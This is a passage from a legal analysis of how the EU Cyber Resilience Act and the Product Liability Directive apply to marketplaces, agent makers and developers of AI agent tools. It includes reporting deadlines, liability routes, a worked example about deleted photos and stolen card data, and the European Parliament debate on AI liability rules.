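Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They report through a shared platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. Authorities cannot fine micro and small manufacturers for missing the 24-hour deadline.

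A marketplace that is only a distributor does not have these reporting duties, even if attackers use it to spread a tampered update. Recital 68 gives malicious code in a manufacturer's update channel as an example of a severe incident, so the developer would have to report it. If the developer is the attacker, the distributor's duty to warn authorities would be more useful than the developer's duty to report, but it does not apply until 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other duties also begin.

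Tools on the market by that date are exempt from the main duties unless they are substantially modified later, though their manufacturers must still report. Under the Commission's draft, all copies of a software version count as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. A script published in November 2027 and never substantially modified could therefore remain exempt from the main duties even for someone who downloads it in 2030. Adding a feature that lets it send email could end that exemption, because recital 39 treats new functions that increase security risk as substantial modifications.

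### Agents and the tools built into them

The contents list of the Commission's draft has no section on app stores, marketplaces or AI agents. The draft says that future guidance may address the overlap with the AI Act, and that the Commission's 2026 work programme includes plans for a European Product Act to update the general framework on which the Cyber Resilience Act is built. That framework contains the general rules on product supply and market surveillance, so changes to it could affect marketplaces.

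Nannini and colleagues include the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws that providers of AI agents must consider together. In their table of agent types, a coding agent triggers the Act if its code goes into products with digital elements. But an agent program that a company supplies commercially for users to install can also be such a product itself, whatever code it writes.

The agent's manufacturer must then exercise due diligence under Article 13(5) when it integrates third-party components, including open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Recital 34 suggests looking for a CE marking, reviewing the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. The duty clearly covers a volunteer's tool that a company ships inside its agent, but probably not every tool that a user later adds from a store, because the recital refers to integration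 during design and development.

### Insecure tools as illegal products

Even a marketplace with no role under the Cyber Resilience Act may have to deal with tools that breach it. Once Article 6 applies in December 2027, it will be illegal to commercially supply a covered tool that fails the security requirements. An operator that knows of such a listing must remove it or risk losing the hosting exemption. If the operator also has duties under Articles 31 and 32 of the Digital Services Act to make random checks and warn buyers, those duties will cover insecure tools.

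Missing paperwork will be easier to prove than a flaw in the code. Article 58 lets authorities act against a product that has no CE marking or declaration of conformity, and a notice to a marketplace could cite the same omission. The omission alone does not prove that the tool is illegal, because a volunteer's tool, a purely remote server or a version published before the deadline may lawfully have neither. To judge the notice, the operator would need to know who supplies the tool, whether they do so commercially, where it runs and when its current version was first published.

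## The Product Liability Directive: when a marketplace must pay for harm

A marketplace that meets all its regulatory duties can still face a claim from a user if a tool destroys their files. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the user doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The Directive mainly targets the manufacturer, and it covers other businesses mostly so that the injured person has somebody to sue inside the EU. A marketplace operator can be liable in five ways, and in only some of them can it avoid liability by naming another business.

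### What the injured person must prove

Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large (recital 30), and a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe (recital 31). A notice that "scans do not guarantee security" would therefore not prevent a tool from being defective if it deletes the files it was supposed to sort.

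Without access to internal records, few users could show why a tool emptied a folder. Under Article 9, once a user has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. Under recital 42, it can include documents the defendant must compile for the purpose. The defendant can also ask for evidence, such as the instructions the user gave the agent. But the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a user who sues only the developer can't rely on Article 9 to get the marketplace's scan results.

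Article 10 also lets the court presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to protect against the kind of damage suffered;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, breaching its safety requirements can trigger the presumption that a product is defective. If a file tool accepts commands from strangers, in breach of the Act, and an intruder uses it to wipe a disk, the user can prove the breach instead of the defect. A missing CE marking probably isn't enough to trigger the presumption, because the marking declares compliance and does not itself protect files. Withdrawing a tool does not amount to admitting a defect either. A court may take a recall into account, but recital 34 rules out presuming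 a defect on that basis alone.

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, which gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, claimants are not expected to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

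Some claims may still fail because an agent was involved. If the agent and the tool are equally plausible causes of a deletion, the user may be unable to show that either was likely to be defective. If the user sues both companies, a court could at least order both to disclose their logs.

In its February 2026 bill to put the Directive into German law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the German federal government assumed that claimants would request disclosure in about 1,000 of roughly 10,000 product liability cases a year. It called the number of cases a rough estimate.

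### Which losses count

Only natural persons can suffer compensable damage under the Directive, and Article 6 limits it to:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for professional purposes.

The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property, because recital 22 excludes data used even partly for work. If a tool ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer uses both for work and at home, she can claim for the laptop but not for family pictures that she also uses in her work portfolio.

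Compensation for lost data includes the cost of restoring it, but an owner with a backup may have no material loss. National law determines whether an owner can claim for distress over permanently lost photographs.

The Directive does not cover leaked data, because recital 20 distinguishes a leak from destruction or corruption. Recital 24 also excludes "pure economic loss", which is money lost without any injury or damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that the Directive does not cover stolen or wasted money. It cites JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. These exclusions are large for agent tools, because an attacker usually has more to gain from passwords and payments than from deleting someone's pictures.

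Where the Directive applies, a marketplace cannot use disclaimers in its terms of service to avoid liability to the injured person (Article 15).

### Tools the marketplace made or branded

An operator is a manufacturer if it develops a tool, has somebody else develop it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. Recital 36 also covers an operator that lets a third party apply its name. The operator is then liable from the start, even if it identifies the real developer.

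A store's logo at the top of its website should not be enough, because the definition refers to a name on the product. Software has no packaging to carry a name, so a court would probably look at the tool's title, its icon and what the user sees when the agent runs it.

An operator also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a tool without the developer's consent and then supplies it. It can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part it did not change.

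### Tools the agent's maker approved

A company that makes an agent is liable for defects in that agent. Under Article 8(1), it is also liable for a defective component connected to the agent "within that manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a connection made by a third party counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. The company may therefore have to pay for harm caused by a defect in an outside developer's tool.

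Recital 50 of the directive describes a smart television that is presented as including a video application, which the buyer has to download from a third party's website. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the application, alongside the application's maker. Under recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to the use of third-party software with its product just by making the two compatible or recommending the software.

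An agent that can connect to any MCP server falls under recital 18, and so does a list of popular tools. An agent advertised as able to book holidays, when an outside plugin does the booking, is much more like the television. A directory of approved tools is somewhere between the two. If the maker reviews every tool and its agent accepts only those that pass, "authorises" fairly describes what the maker does. The maker can answer that it reviews tools to filter out malware, and that treating review as consent would reward competitors who check nothing. That is a serious policy objection, but it doesn't fit the wording well, because the Directive's test is whether the manufacturer authorised the connection, not why. The claimant's case is weaker if users can also install unapproved tools and approval only adds a badge.

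Consent does not have to be given by contract. The German government chose the word *Einverständnis*, which means agreement in a general sense, because the literal translations of "authorise" and "consent" refer only to legal transactions in German law.

An agent maker that has consented cannot defend itself by showing that the tool was safe when it was approved. Article 11(2) removes that defence where the defect comes from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. The injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent maker or the tool developer. An agent maker that pays can try to recover the money from the developer, unless the developer was a small company when it released the tool and the agent maker had waived that right by contract.

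Without consent, only the tool's developer is liable, and only if the tool is itself a product. This could mean that nobody is liable under the Directive for a skill made only of words.

### Tools imported from outside the EU

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable in the same way and likewise cannot avoid liability by naming someone else. Article 4(12) defines an importer as anyone who "places a product from a third country on the Union market". Placing a product on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time.

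These definitions work for physical goods, but the Directive does not specify who imports a download. A store that delivers a Canadian developer's tool from its own servers could be the first to supply it in the EU. But if the developer already offers the same tool to Europeans on its own website, the developer has arguably placed it on the market itself, so the store would be a distributor at most. The European Commission's draft guidance on software versions under the Cyber Resilience Act supports this reading, though it does not govern the Directive.

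It is also unclear whether an importer must be in the EU. The Directive's definition does not require this, though the Cyber Resilience Act does. Article 8 refers to cases with no importer "established within the Union", which suggests that an importer could be established elsewhere. On that reading, an American store could be the importer of an American developer's tool. But according to Recital 37, importer liability is meant to ensure an enforceable claim, and a second defendant abroad would do little to achieve that.

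Article 8 also makes authorised representatives and fulfilment service providers liable for a foreign manufacturer's products. An authorised representative is someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out specified tasks. A fulfilment service provider performs at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. A claimant might compare storing and delivering files to warehousing and dispatching, but those words describe handling parcels, and a court would have to read them broadly to cover files.

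### Distributors and the one-month request

A marketplace that commercially supplies other people's tools is a distributor. To hold it liable under Article 8(3), an injured person must first ask it to identify a manufacturer, importer, authorised representative or fulfilment provider established in the EU, or the distributor that supplied it with the tool. If the marketplace fails to do so within one month, it is liable as well.

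A store that carries a tool from a company in Lyon can give the company's name. A store that took the tool from another marketplace that is also a distributor can name that marketplace, and the injured person then repeats the request there. In both cases, the store needs only good records to answer the request.

Naming the developer is not enough if the developer is not established in the EU, but in Brazil for example, and nobody in the EU has taken on one of the listed roles. The developer does not count as the store's "own distributor" either, because the definition of a distributor excludes the manufacturer. On the more natural reading, the store must then pay, even if its records are complete. It could object that there is no EU business for it to identify, but Article 8(3) applies where an EU operator "cannot be identified", and accepting the objection would leave the injured person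 with the unenforceable claim that recital 37 is meant to prevent.

The store's best protection is therefore to require developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before their tools go on sale. But the representative becomes liable for defects in the developer's tools and will want a fee that reflects the risk, which a hobbyist giving away a calendar tool is unlikely to pay.

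The request may also come late. The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable operator's identity, and the right generally expires ten years after the product reached the market. By the time the request comes, the platform may have deleted the trader's details under the Digital Services Act's six-month rule and be unable to identify the trader.

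### Platforms that look like the seller

A store that only brings developers and users together is not a distributor, but Article 8(4) applies the same one-month request to it if it meets two conditions. Consumers must be able to conclude distance contracts with traders there, and, under Article 6(3), an average consumer would have to think that the platform or someone under its control supplies the product. Such a store can defend itself by showing that its pages make the real supplier clear or by naming an EU operator in time.

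This route matters only for operators that do not also act as manufacturer, importer or distributor. Under Recital 38, a platform in one of those roles is liable as such, while a mere intermediary keeps the hosting exemption. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a store that delivers developers' files could be classed as either a distributor or an intermediary. If a court finds that it is a distributor, the court will not need to ask what consumers believed.

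If no business can be held liable, or the liable ones are insolvent, Article 8(5) lets member states pay victims from a compensation scheme but does not require them to set one up.

### Deleted photographs and a stolen card

Suppose that in 2027 a woman in Hamburg buys a photo-sorting tool that runs on her laptop. The developer is a small company in Brazil with no importer or representative in the EU. A defect in the tool deletes her family photographs and leaks her card details, which thieves use to spend €3,000. A recovery firm restores the photographs for €600.

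If she found the tool through a registry that only linked to the developer's download page, the registry owes her nothing. It did not make, brand or supply the tool, and she made no contract through it. She can sue the developer for the €600, but collecting it in Brazil could cost more.

If a store sold the tool under its own brand, the store is liable for the €600 as the manufacturer, even if it tells her about the Brazilian company. If the store's brand was only on the listing and the checkout page, with the developer's name hidden in the terms, she must first send the request. The store then has a month to name an EU operator, which it can't do because there isn't one.

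If the tool came from the agent maker's directory of approved tools, she would argue that the maker authorised the connection and is liable for the tool as a component of its agent. If the court treated approval as only a recommendation, she could use the one-month request instead, provided the maker supplied the tool commercially or its directory appeared to be the seller.

The defendant may argue that she should have kept a backup, and Article 13 lets national law reduce her compensation for her own fault. The article does not allow a reduction because somebody else, such as the company running the agent, also contributed to the damage.

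None of the three has to pay the €3,000 under the Directive. The thieves' purchases came from the leak, not the deletion, so they didn't result from damage that Article 6 covers. To recover that money, she would have to turn to her bank, data protection law or a claim based on fault.

### When the new rules begin

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A tool released in Europe by then does not come under the new rules just because a store adds it to its catalogue later. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products released on the 9th under neither the new directive nor the old one. The EU corrected the date in May.

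An update brings such a tool under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification. Under Article 4(18), the test for this is the one in the relevant product safety law. If that law has none, the update must change the tool's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard or alter or increase an existing one. The ten-year expiry period restarts when the modified version reaches the market.

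Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, confirms that Germany has passed its law, which takes effect on that date. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of the vote in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The government's bill reproduced the Directive's conditions for distributors and platforms almost word for word. Article 3 left little room for changes, because it forbids member states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules unless the Directive says otherwise.

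In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot sue a marketplace under the Directive itself, because an EU directive does not impose obligations directly on private parties. That country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### Claims based on fault and the dispute over new rules

The Directive leaves other national claims in place. In Germany, the Bundesregierung notes, injured people can still sue a manufacturer under the civil code for breaching a duty of care, but they must prove fault. Someone suing a marketplace on this basis might allege that the operator kept selling a tool after credible warnings that it stole card details. An operator that ignored such warnings would probably also lose its hosting exemption. Even then, the claimant would not be certain to recover the €3,000, because the general rule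 in German tort law protects health and property but not money as such. A claim for breach of contract or under data protection law could be more promising.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims of this kind. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the harm. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

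The withdrawal divided the European Parliament in a debate on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members want new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak argued that Europeans hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat AI companies the same way. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. In an interview shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. He also thinks it is still hard to prove fault and causation when AI systems act autonomously.

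Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the proposal but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

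The division does not follow party lines exactly. In the same debate, Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for an international inspection regime with liability requirements. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, counts Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's point about competitiveness is a reason to accept those gaps, but the AI Act does not fill them, since it gives the woman in Hamburg no general right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive does give her such a right, but it does not cover her €3,000. A new law might not help her against a marketplace either, because the proposals targeted companies that develop AI, and a store that only distributes tools may not be one of them.
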